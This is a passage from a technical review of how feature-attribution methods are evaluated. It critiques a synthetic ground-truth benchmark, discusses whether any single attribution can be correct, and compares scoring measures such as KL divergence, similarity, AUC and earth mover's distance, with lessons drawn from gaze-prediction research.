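| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 1.551 | 0.007 | 5.315 | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 1.915 | 0.522 | 0.790 | – | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | – | 0.386 | 1.784 | – | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | – | 0.424 | 1.055 | – | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 | 1.204 |

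The paper concludes that no method does well everywhere and that different families of methods suit different kinds of data. The results are weak evidence for the second claim, because only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three kinds of data and the definition of g changed with the data, from removing a part to lowering a feature by one step.

### Why the scores disagree on images

On the silhouettes, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rank first by similarity and LIME ranks last, but LIME ranks first by KL. LIME also ranks first on the benchmark's third score, a version of AUC that measures how well an attribution separates important pixels from random ones. LIME scores 0.932 and KernelSHAP 0.848, while the other methods score between 0.500 and 0.573, close to chance.

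Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. These methods therefore put little weight on the background, even if they can't tell which part of the bird matters. An attribution spread over the whole bird also avoids near-zero shares for relevant pixels, which KL penalizes heavily. (The gap between LIME and KernelSHAP may partly reflect effort, since LIME used 1,500 altered images per explanation and KernelSHAP only 25.)

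The standard deviations suggest a further problem. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation is 0.430, close to the maximum of about 0.485 for a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.380. The similarity must therefore have been close to 0 on many images and close to 1 on many others. Near-perfect matches are surprising here because g is constant across each part of the bird, while gradient maps usually vary from pixel to pixel.

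One possible explanation is that some of the maps were flat. Suppose a method gives every pixel the same value. On a third of the images, no removal changes the output, so g is all zeros and smoothing makes it uniform. On the rest, g is spread evenly over 5.5% of the picture. The method's average similarity would then be 0.37 and its average KL 1.93, with standard deviations of 0.45 and 1.37. The gradient's reported figures are 0.378 ± 0.427 and 1.903 ± 1.517. A flat map would also have an AUC of 0.5, and the gradient's is 0.500 ± 0.026.

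A method that found nothing could apparently have come close to first place on similarity, and the results include no uniform or random attribution that would rule this out. This doesn't prove that the gradient maps were empty. At least one published figure must also be wrong. KernelSHAP's similarity has a reported standard deviation of 1.210, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The same number appears as the standard deviation of its KL, so it is probably a copying error.

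The score also depends on how g spreads credit within a part. Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part, so where in the wing a method places attribution doesn't matter. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti compare individual pixels and give every pixel of a part the same value. As with the tetrominoes, a method that correctly highlights the few pixels a network relies on will then score badly.

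If each pixel receives the part's whole drop in output, as the paper's description suggests, large parts gain importance from their size. Suppose removing a beak of 200 pixels lowers the output by 0.4, and removing wings of 4,000 pixels lowers it by 0.1. The beak has 80% of the measured importance. But the beak's pixels sum to 200 × 0.4 = 80 and the wings' pixels sum to 4,000 × 0.1 = 400, so after rescaling the beak's share in g is only 17%. An attribution that gave the beak 80% and the wings 20%, spread evenly within each, would have a KL of 0.928. Dividing each part's drop by its number of pixels would fix this.

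As in AttributionLab, g also depends on which output the researcher explains. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score of 6 before the final sigmoid, and removing one part lowers it to 2 while removing another lowers it to 4. The drops are 4 and 2, so g is (0.67, 0.33). Measured in probabilities, the drops are 0.117 and 0.016, so g is (0.88, 0.12). An attribution that matched the first g exactly would have a KL divergence of 0.125 from the second.

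### Time series without a reference score

On the time series, RISE has the lowest KL, at 0.790, and the highest similarity and AUC. Whether 0.790 is a good score depends on how much of the outline matters. If the important parts make up half of it and share the importance evenly, a uniform attribution has a KL of 0.693 and a similarity of 0.5, about as good as RISE. RISE's AUC of 0.709 is better evidence that it found some of the important parts, since a uniform attribution would score 0.5.

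KernelSHAP's KL of 5.315 is high, but with 1,251 steps even a uniform attribution could score up to log 1,251, or 7.13, if only one step mattered. The similarity of 0.007 is more informative, and probably means KernelSHAP put nearly all its weight on a few scattered steps. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti suggest that this happened because KernelSHAP treated closely related neighboring steps as separate features, and that their choice of background data may also have worsened its result. The result is better evidence against this way of using KernelSHAP than against Shapley values in general.

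The intervention also differs from what the methods do. Cutting a wing off the bird can shorten the outline and shift every later step of the series, whereas RISE changes values without moving the rest. Even an exact measurement of the effect of masking part of the series could therefore differ from g.

### The gradient's win on tabular data

The gradient's KL of 0.092 on the table is by far the best result in the benchmark, and it follows largely from the definition of g. This is an inference from the paper's formulas, not something the paper reports. For a small change in a feature, the change in a smooth output is roughly the slope times the size of the change:

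gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 · ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

Rescaling cancels the factor of 0.01 and leaves each feature's share of the gradient. The benchmark takes absolute values of the gradient, so signs are also unlikely to cause a mismatch. The test therefore compares the gradient with a close approximation of it.

The other methods, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP, use the benchmark's baseline of zero, so they estimate how much each feature contributed to the difference between the output at x and the output at zero. For example, suppose the output is the weighted sum of sines, ignoring the threshold, and x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5). The first feature has contributed the most, but its sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so lowering it slightly has little effect. The one-step definition therefore gives g = (0.235, 0.510, 0.255), while defining removal as setting a feature to zero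 gives g = (0.651, 0.233, 0.116).

| Attribution | e | KL, one-step g | KL, set-to-zero g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.228, 0.515, 0.257) | 0.0001 | 0.406 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.651, 0.233, 0.116) | 0.360 | 0 |
| Uniform | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.066 | 0.229 |

Each method gets an almost perfect score under one definition and does worse than a uniform attribution under the other, though neither method is wrong about the function. An applicant needs the first definition to learn which small change would most improve their score, and the second to learn what made it so high.

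The actual network outputs a probability, which is probably close to 0 or 1 for most inputs because the network was trained on yes-or-no labels. For those inputs, one step changes the output only slightly. Rescaling turns these small changes into a full distribution, so an input far from the threshold counts as much in the average as one where a single step could reverse the prediction.

The difference in definitions doesn't fully explain why integrated gradients scored 1.983, far above the 0.360 in this example. Near-zero shares are a likely cause. LORE has a similarity of 0.784, so on average nearly four fifths of its weight matches g, yet its KL is 1.204. A KL that high alongside so much overlap must come mostly from inputs on which LORE gave a relevant feature almost nothing. The size of that penalty depends on the smoothing constant, and the paper doesn't state its value. (The constant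 of 10⁻¹⁰ among its settings belongs to DeepLIFT.)

Rescaling may also create zeros. For a plot of the time series, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti subtract the smallest value and divide by the range, but they don't say whether they did the same before computing the scores. With three features, this rescaling would always set the lowest one to zero. In the example above, it would raise the KL of integrated gradients from 0.360 to 2.92 with a smoothing constant of 10⁻¹⁰.

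The standard deviations fit this explanation. The gradient's KL is 0.092 ± 0.618, which would result from a score of about 4.2 on 2% of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The standard deviation is also larger than the mean for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP. A few extreme inputs may therefore account for much of the difference between methods, so reporting the median KL as well would be useful.

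Any measured g favors the methods that most resemble the measurement. The formula for g is occlusion applied to whole parts, so an occlusion method that removed the same parts in the same way would have a KL of exactly 0. The measured g also shares occlusion's weaknesses, such as giving no credit to either of two redundant parts. Defenders can reply that clean removal is only possible on synthetic data, and that the benchmark shows which methods come closest to it without knowing what the parts are. This is a sensible use of the benchmark, provided that users of an attribution want to know the effect of removing one part.

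## The view that no single attribution is correct

On tabular data, the gradient scored best on the intervention-based benchmark largely because the benchmark's g was close to a gradient. Skeptics think every benchmark has this problem. They argue that "importance" refers to several different quantities and that each attribution method computes one of them. The method that computes the quantity the benchmark's designer chose as g then scores best, and a bad score may mean only that a method computes a different quantity.

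### Two exact answers for one function

Suppose a lender gives an applicant two points for each year at their current address and one point for each thousand dollars of savings:

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂

An applicant with one year and four thousand dollars, x = (1, 4), gets 6 points. The slopes are 2 and 1, so the gradient gives (2/3, 1/3) after rescaling. Setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the score by 2 and by 4, which gives (1/3, 2/3). Each attribution is exact by its own definition. If a researcher uses one as g and scores the other against it,

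KL(g‖e) = (2/3) · log 2 + (1/3) · log(1/2) = (1/3) · log 2 ≈ 0.231

and the JS divergence is 0.057. A uniform attribution has a KL of only 0.057 from either answer and a JS of 0.014, so here too an exact method scores worse than no method at all.

As in the tabular benchmark, the gradient suits an applicant who wants to raise their score, and removal suits one who wants to know where it came from. There is no technical reason to prefer either. The gradient depends on the units. If the lender recorded savings in hundreds of dollars, the slopes would be 2 and 0.1, and the first feature's share would rise to 95%. Removal doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the baseline. Compared with an applicant who has no years and three thousand dollars, the differences are 2 and 1 points, so removal gives (2/3, 1/3), the same as the gradient with savings in thousands.

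### Features that work together

More definitions come apart when features interact. Take two features that are each 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 only if both are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, three reasonable definitions give these raw attributions:

| Definition | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when one feature is removed from the input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
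| Rise in output when one feature is added to the baseline | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

For OR, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both attributions are zero and can't be normalized into a distribution to score. Smoothing them first would give (0.5, 0.5), which matches the Shapley values perfectly, but only because of the smoothing. For AND, removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, so the attributions sum to 2, although removing both features also lowers the output by only 1. Normalizing the attributions hides this discrepancy.

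Shapley values always add up to the change in output, but here they are the same for AND and OR. Someone who sees only the Shapley values therefore can't tell that changing one feature would reverse the output of AND but not of OR.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a case where this matters. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payment and the inquiries. Correcting either the history or the credit use alone would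 lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason, based on the notice, to check it.

If g came from single corrections, the Shapley values would have a KL of only 0.059, even though the two lists differ completely in their top two reasons. But single corrections aren't a general solution either. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

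The case for Shapley values as the one correct attribution depends on the choice of v(S), the value of each set of features. Defenders rightly point out that once v is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy four conditions: the values add up to the total, features with identical contributions get equal credit, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the attribution for a sum of two games is the sum of their attributions. But *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists four options for v, each of which leads to different Shapley values: the expected output after setting the features in S, the expected output after observing them, the model's prediction error with only those features, and the output with the other features set to a baseline. The four conditions also assume that the user wants to divide up a total, which the applicant looking for an error does not.

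*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) avoids dividing credit between individual features by scoring groups of features. It argues that one number per feature can't represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. For AND, the pair of inputs could receive all the credit. This describes the function better, but a benchmark would need a g defined over groups, and most existing methods don't produce group scores.

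### Approximations that fit in different places

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all do the same thing: they replace the model f with a simple, usually linear, model h that imitates it near the input x. In symbols,

h* = the h that minimises E[loss(f, h, x′)]

where x′ is a random variation of x, and the loss measures how far h is from f in its outputs or its slopes. The methods differ in the variations and the loss:

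- The gradient uses tiny random shifts of x and matches slopes. SmoothGrad does the same with larger shifts.
- Integrated gradients multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 and matches slopes.
- LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and match outputs, each with its own weighting of the combinations.

DeepLIFT and GradCAM don't fit this scheme.

From this, Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over the whole input space. However accurate an explanation is in one neighborhood, its worst error is at least d in some other neighborhood. For example, every straight line misses the curve f(x) = x² by at least 0.5 somewhere between x = 0 and x = 2. The line given by the gradient at x = 1 is nearly perfect close to that point, but it misses by 1 at both ends.

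The theorem is correct, but it shows little more than that a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, and the neighborhood where an explanation fails may be one nobody cares about. It also doesn't imply any failure when f is linear, because d is then zero, so it doesn't explain the disagreement about the lender's score. A separate result in the same paper explains that disagreement. For a linear function, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

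An experiment by Han and colleagues bears more directly on benchmarks. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 of its predictions with each method, and altered the features that the method ranked lowest. A method scored better if the prediction changed less. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input scored best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad scored best. The network and the explanations were the same in both tests, so the choice of alteration determined which methods scored best. This finding strongly supports the skeptics' claim about benchmarks, since Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with other models and a second dataset.

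However, they don't conclude that all methods are equally good. They propose that if the model is simple enough for h to copy exactly, the explanation should recover the model. For continuous features, this principle favors the gradient, and it would make (2/3, 1/3) the right answer for the lender. They support this principle with the function sin(πx), which is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. Removing the feature at x = 1 doesn't change the output, even though the output is changing rapidly there. The principle is reasonable for someone who wants to reconstruct the model, but an applicant who asks where their 6 points came from needs the weights multiplied by the values.

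### What an exact attribution can leave out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method that computes one of these quantities well is not guaranteed to give even a rough idea of the others. The results cover methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

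Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Take two models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, and then follows f(x) = 2 − x.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the feature increases the output of A and lowers the output of B, so a positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output. A feature with an attribution of zero may also have a large effect, by a similar construction.

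The general theorem says that for any two ways the model might behave near the input, no rule based only on the attribution can reliably tell them apart. Let the sensitivity be the chance that the user detects a behavior when it is present and the specificity the chance that they rule it out when it is absent, each for the least favorable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions like B, which behave in any chosen way inside that range and bend outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

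Results about the least favorable model can be misleading if such models are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. A simple example is the family of parabolas f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and baseline values with mean zero and variance 0.75. The attribution is a/4 − 1, which is positive only when a > 4, while the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a > 0.5. The two have opposite signs for about 31% of these models.

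They then tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each of ten networks per dataset, they took 20 examples and varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attribution correctly indicated which way the model's output changed, or whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are less informative because each feature was a single pixel, and few people ask what a small change to one pixel would do.

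These results show that SHAP and integrated gradients can be accurate and still be useless for a question about small changes. In the example above, 1 is exactly how much the output rose between the baseline and the input. The theorem assumes a user who knows nothing about the model beyond its attribution. On a synthetic task, the researcher knows the data and the training procedure, which makes many of the possible models very unlikely, so the theorem doesn't imply that SHAP will fail on any particular benchmark.

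Bilodeau and colleagues mention two exceptions. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that local explanations can also be informative about larger changes, depending on what else the user knows about the model. If the user knows only that the model is a polynomial, its output and slope at one point reveal nothing about its classifications elsewhere, because a polynomial can fit any set of labels. But if the slope can't change faster than some rate β, a positive slope s in some direction guarantees that the output stays above its starting value for any move in that direction shorter than 2s/β.

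### Several ways to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by asking what it means for a feature not to matter. They distinguish five answers:

1. The feature has no association with the target.
2. It adds no information about the target once the other features are known.
3. Leaving it out doesn't make the best available model less accurate.
4. The function doesn't depend on it.
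5. Changing it in the world wouldn't change the target.

These definitions of relevance often conflict. In the XOR task, each of the first two tokens is uninformative on its own but informative once the other is known. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, it adds no information once blood pressure is known, but it still has an effect. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the model averages the two, the function depends on both, although either could be dropped without losing information.

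Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of the senses coincide under certain conditions. For example, the first and fifth coincide if the feature's values were assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. The second and fourth coincide if the features determine the target exactly, no feature is redundant, and the function is smooth enough.

They also built ten synthetic tasks, each with six structured features and twelve noise features. In the first three tasks (a weighted sum, a sum of squares and a sum of products of pairs), all six structured features matter in every sense. In the other seven, at least some features matter in some senses but not in others. In the task with near-copies, integrated gradients put a lot of weight on the copies, while lasso, a form of linear regression that drops unneeded features, gave them none. Each result is correct in one sense, because the function uses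 the copies but doesn't need them.

### What a benchmark can still test

If the skeptics are right, a single ranking of all attribution methods makes no sense. But their argument goes too far if it defines importance as whatever a method computes, because then every method is perfect by definition and no evidence could count against it. The disagreement about the lender's score shows only that two questions have different answers, and each question may still have a correct one.

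Researchers can therefore fix the question first and score only the methods that claim to answer it. Shanklin and colleagues break the choice into three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response to each, and how to combine the results. They then ask which choices suit the explanation's purpose. For the lender's notice, they examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that uses Shapley values and a reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who barely qualified, because the notice is meant to tell applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their example uses a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every feature. How to treat factors that act together remains open, because the notice has several purposes and they support different choices.

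Under this approach, a score measures how well a method estimates a stated quantity. A high KL for KernelSHAP against exact Shapley values, for example, is an error regardless of how else attribution might be defined. However, scores for different questions can't be compared, so no method is best overall. A precise question may also make the attribution method unnecessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to check whether it is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that its output can't change too quickly as its inputs change. Attribution methods would then be worth testing mainly as substitutes that need less computation than answering the question directly.

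Some methods also lack a clear definition of relevance. A popular measure for decision trees credits a feature with the improvement from each split that uses it, but Raskutti and colleagues couldn't identify any one sense of relevance that it measures.

A benchmark that compares methods with different aims could instead use tasks on which the main definitions agree. The first three tasks of Raskutti and colleagues are candidates. A method that misses a feature on these tasks has missed one that matters under all of those definitions. For instance, on the products of pairs, a variant of Shapley values called MinShap gave all six structured features a score of zero. MinShap scores a feature by its smallest contribution to any set of other features, and a feature in this task has no predictive value without its partner.

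But the definitions agree only about which features matter, not how much. In the weighted sum, all six features have the same weight, so the gradient gives each a sixth of the credit. Removal against a baseline of zero gives each a share proportional to the size of its value. The features in that task are normally distributed, and the removal shares have an average KL of about 0.36 from the gradient's. Scoring with a divergence requires tasks on which the shares match too, such as the lender's function at (1, 1), where the gradient, removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (2/3, 1/3). Such tasks are so simple that they hardly separate the methods, as the weighted sum in XAI-Units showed. They mostly check for programming mistakes, and they leave out the interactions and correlations that make attribution difficult.

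The weakest requirement for an attribution is that it give irrelevant features no credit. In each of the ten tasks, the twelve noise features are irrelevant in all five senses, so no reasonable definition would give them credit. The researcher can report the share of the attribution that falls on them without deciding how to divide the rest. The minimum KL of log(1/a) from the benchmarks with masks also applies here, where a is the share on the other six features. This minimum holds however g divides the credit among those six. For a uniform attribution over all 18 features, it is 1.099.

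This test works on complicated tasks as well as simple ones, but the researcher has to choose the irrelevant features carefully. A suppressor variable doesn't qualify, because it is irrelevant to the target but not to the model. A trained network may also have learned a slight dependence on the noise features by chance, and an attribution method is then correct to report it. The researcher can rule out such a dependence by shuffling the noise features and checking that the output stays the same.

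The test also has little power to separate good methods. If the model ignores a feature, the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values all give it zero, so the test would catch only methods like RISE and approximation errors. In the lender's example, neither feature is irrelevant, so attributions of (1, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) would all pass. Requiring every relevant feature to receive a nonzero score would be stricter but no longer neutral, because single removals correctly give both features of OR zero.

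## Whether a divergence is the right score

Even when researchers agree on the true attribution g, they must choose how to measure an attribution's distance from it, and that choice can reverse a ranking. On the bird silhouettes, LIME ranked first by KL divergence and last by similarity.

### The case for a divergence

Many benchmarks turn an attribution into a yes-or-no map by highlighting every feature above some cutoff. They then compute a score such as intersection over union, the number of features that are both highlighted and relevant divided by the number that are either. This score depends on the cutoff. In the XOR task, where g = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the attribution A = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) scores 1 with a cutoff of 0.2 and 0.5 with a cutoff of 0.05. A divergence needs no cutoff and uses every feature's share of the attribution.

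KL also heavily penalizes missing a relevant feature, which suits some purposes well. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses race can tolerate a method that gives a little weight to irrelevant columns, but not one that gives race a share of zero when the model uses it.

A low KL also guarantees that little of the weight is misplaced. The fraction of misplaced weight is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares. It can't exceed √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 means that at most 10% of the weight is misplaced. The reverse doesn't hold, since an attribution can misplace very little weight and still have an infinite KL.

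Finally, a divergence yields one number from a smooth formula, so it can also serve as a training loss, as it did in *CXPlain*.

### What the shares stand for

The main objection is that attribution shares aren't probabilities of anything. KL comes from a setting in which events occur with probabilities g and someone predicts them with probabilities e. It measures how much more surprising the events are, on average, to someone who believes e than to someone who knows g. A prediction of zero means the event can't happen, so an infinite penalty is reasonable if it does.

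Penalizing zeros heavily makes sense for human gaze. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* explains that under KL a zero in a predicted gaze map means that nobody can look at that spot, whereas most other scores treat it only as a low value. In an attribution, a zero means that a feature contributed nothing, which may be only slightly wrong. Suppose the true shares are (0.98, 0.02) and a method returns (1, 0). Its KL is infinite, although it misplaces only 2% of the weight. A uniform attribution misplaces 48% and has a KL of 0.595. Smoothing doesn't reliably fix this. With a constant of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the MIT Saliency Benchmark uses for gaze predictions, the nearly perfect attribution would score 0.623, still worse than the uniform one. JS gives more sensible values, with 0.007 for the nearly perfect attribution and 0.177 for the uniform one.

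KL keeps its meaning in one kind of task, where exactly one feature is responsible for each input, as in some of the anomalies in *ACE*. A method could then report the probability that each feature is the responsible one. Its KL score would be −log eₖ, a standard score for forecasts that is best on average when the reported probabilities are accurate. But the usual attribution methods don't report such probabilities.

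A second objection applies when g comes from a mask. The mask says which features are relevant, and the researcher divides the credit equally because something has to go into the formula. We can separate what the mask says from what the researcher added. Let a be the share of the attribution on the relevant features, and let e′ be the attribution on those features alone, rescaled to sum to one. Then

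KL(g‖e) = log(1/a) + KL(g‖e′)

The first term measures the credit that went to irrelevant features. The second measures how much the split of credit among the relevant features differs from g, so with a mask it depends entirely on the convention of equal shares. All of A's score of 0.223 comes from the first term, while all of the 1.273 for B = (0.98, 0.02, 0, 0) comes from the second. Someone who trusts only the mask would therefore call B perfect and A flawed, whereas KL ranks A above B.

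### Other scores for the same four attributions

In symbols, the similarity score from the bird silhouettes is

similarity = Σᵢ min(gᵢ, eᵢ)

This equals one minus the total variation distance, so a similarity of 0.8 means that 20% of the weight is in the wrong place.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, counting ties as half. A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1.

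The share of the attribution on relevant features, a, is also called the mass inside the mask. It is the highest similarity the attribution could reach under any division of credit among those features.

Rank correlation compares the order of the features in g with their order in e. The table uses Spearman's version, which replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

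| Attribution | KL(g‖e) | JS | Similarity | AUC | Mass inside | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B (0.98, 0.02, 0, 0) | 1.273 | 0.177 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| C (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | undefined |
| D (1, 0, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.216 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.58 |

A has the best score in every column except mass, where B and D are perfect. Mass doesn't penalize D for missing a relevant token altogether. That is an advantage if the model might use only one of the relevant tokens, but a serious flaw if it needs both, as in the XOR task.

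AUC gives A and B the same perfect score because it depends only on the order of the values. B gives the first token 49 times the weight of the second, but the second token's 0.02 still ranks above the zeros given to the other tokens. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) makes the same point about AUC's dependence on order in studies of gaze. Unlike mass, AUC lowers D's score, but only to 0.75.

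B, C and D have nearly the same similarity. All misplaced weight counts equally in this measure, so a method that concentrates on one relevant token can score the same as one that ignores the string. JS usually leads to similar conclusions, because it is at most log 2 times the total variation distance and at least half the square of that distance. Similarity is easier to interpret than JS.

Precision and recall need a cutoff. Precision is the fraction of highlighted features that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of relevant features that the method highlights. With a cutoff of 0.2, A has perfect precision and recall, while B has a recall of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.01, B is perfect and A's precision falls to 0.5. One way to avoid choosing a cutoff is to highlight as many features as are truly relevant. Clark and colleagues do this for their tetrominoes, which makes precision and recall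 equal. (The name is not standard, since AttributionLab uses "precision" for the mass inside the mask.)

Shuffling the features in the same way in g and e doesn't change similarity, AUC, KL or JS, so none of these scores takes account of where features are. Researchers sometimes describe similarity and AUC as if they did. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* credits similarity with preserving spatial structure, and leaves out AUC for tables because tables have no such structure. A better reason to leave out AUC is that all three features in that table usually matter, so there are no irrelevant ones to compare them with.

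### When nearness should count

Suppose the true importance g is entirely on position 1 of four. One method puts all its weight on position 2, and another puts all its weight on position 4. Neither overlaps with g, so both have a JS divergence of log 2, an infinite KL divergence and a similarity of zero.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) tells them apart. It treats the attribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into g, where work is the amount moved times the distance. The first method has to move all its weight by one position and the second by three, so their distances are 1 and 3. For features in a line, one unit apart, the general formula is

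EMD = Σₖ |(g₁ + … + gₖ) − (e₁ + … + eₖ)|

Images need a search for the cheapest way to move the weight, which takes far more computation.

A score should account for distance when being slightly off is a smaller mistake than being far off, as is often true for pixels and time steps. For instance, GradCAM's coarse heat maps may spill a few pixels over an object's edge. A user would still look at the right object, but KL and similarity score the spilled weight as if it had landed in the opposite corner.

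The distance between features shouldn't count for columns in a table, because their order is arbitrary. If we treat the four XOR tokens as columns, D has an EMD of 0.5 and the uniform attribution has an EMD of 1.0. If we then reorder the columns so that the relevant tokens are first and last, D's EMD rises to 1.5 and the uniform attribution's falls to 0.5, although the model and the attributions haven't changed. It's less clear whether distance should count for words, since "not" and "good" can be neighbors and still play very different roles.

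Even in images, nearby pixels can belong to different things. A bird's eye is close to its beak, so EMD would only slightly penalize a method that attributes the beak's effect to the eye, though this is a real error. Similarly, the suppressors in the tetromino images include pixels just outside a shape. EMD penalizes weight on these pixels only slightly, while the mass inside the mask counts all of it as error. This may be why Clark and colleagues saw the largest effect of smoothing in the mass scores, on the images in which the shapes moved and rotated.

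EMD can also give a better score to an attribution that misses every important pixel than to one that finds some of them. Suppose the importance is split equally among the four corners of a square whose sides are 20 pixels long. An attribution entirely on the empty center has an EMD of 14.1, which is lower, and so better, than the 17.1 of one entirely on a single corner.

Rescaling the earth mover's distance (EMD) can make a poor attribution look good. Clark and colleagues divide the EMD by the largest distance between any two pixels and subtract the result from 1. If the only relevant pixel were at the center of one of their 64-by-64 images, a uniform attribution would score about 0.73.

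### What studies of gaze prediction found

Researchers who predict where people look have compared these scores more thoroughly than attribution researchers have. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* took the true gaze maps for 300 photographs and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. It then measured how much each score worsened, as a percentage of the gap between the scores of a perfect map and a uniform one. EMD worsened by 2%, AUC by 17% and similarity by 33%. KL worsened by 122%, so a map that was right about three quarters of the important pixels scored worse than the uniform map. With three quarters of those pixels set to zero, KL worsened by 391% and AUC by 60%.

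The map of one viewer's gaze scored an AUC of 0.80 at predicting where the other viewers looked, compared with 0.50 for a uniform map. But its KL was worse than the uniform map's, at 6.19 compared with 2.09, because one person looks at only a few spots and leaves most of the map empty.

The experiments didn't include JS, but we can calculate it for a similar case with attributions. Suppose 10% of the features are relevant and equally important, and a method misses a quarter of them but is otherwise perfect. Its JS is 0.096, which is 18% of the uniform attribution's 0.526. With 100 relevant features and a smoothing constant of 10⁻¹⁰, its KL is 4.39, nearly twice the uniform attribution's 2.303. The problem is therefore with KL, not with divergences in general.

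Riche, Duvinage and colleagues (2013), in *Saliency and Human Fixations*, used twelve scores to rank twelve gaze models on 235 photographs. Five of the scores, including similarity, linear correlation and a version of AUC, gave almost identical rankings. KL was the outlier, and it disagreed most visibly with shuffled AUC, which compares the predicted values at the spots people looked at with the values at spots that drew attention in other photographs. The HFT model came fourth by KL and last by shuffled AUC. Across all twelve models, the two rankings are almost uncorrelated (the rank correlation works out at −0.03).

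Riche and colleagues attribute KL's disagreement with the other scores to its ignoring the distance between pixels. This can't be the main reason, because similarity ignores that distance too and agreed closely with the others. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* attributes the disagreement to KL's strong sensitivity to values near zero, which fits better. That explanation also fits the finding that the scores agreed much more once researchers had tuned the models' blur, scale and preference for the center of the picture. Blurring an attribution would affect its KL similarly, but the benchmark would then test the blurred version instead of the method's own output.

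Riche and colleagues recommend reporting KL, shuffled AUC and one of the five scores that agree. According to the later study, linear correlation or a closely related score is enough for general comparisons of gaze models. The study recommends KL for models that predict probabilities, KL or AUC for detection tasks where missing a target has serious consequences, and similarity where the relative importance of regions matters. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) reports broad agreement that the scores complement each other, even though their rankings often conflict.

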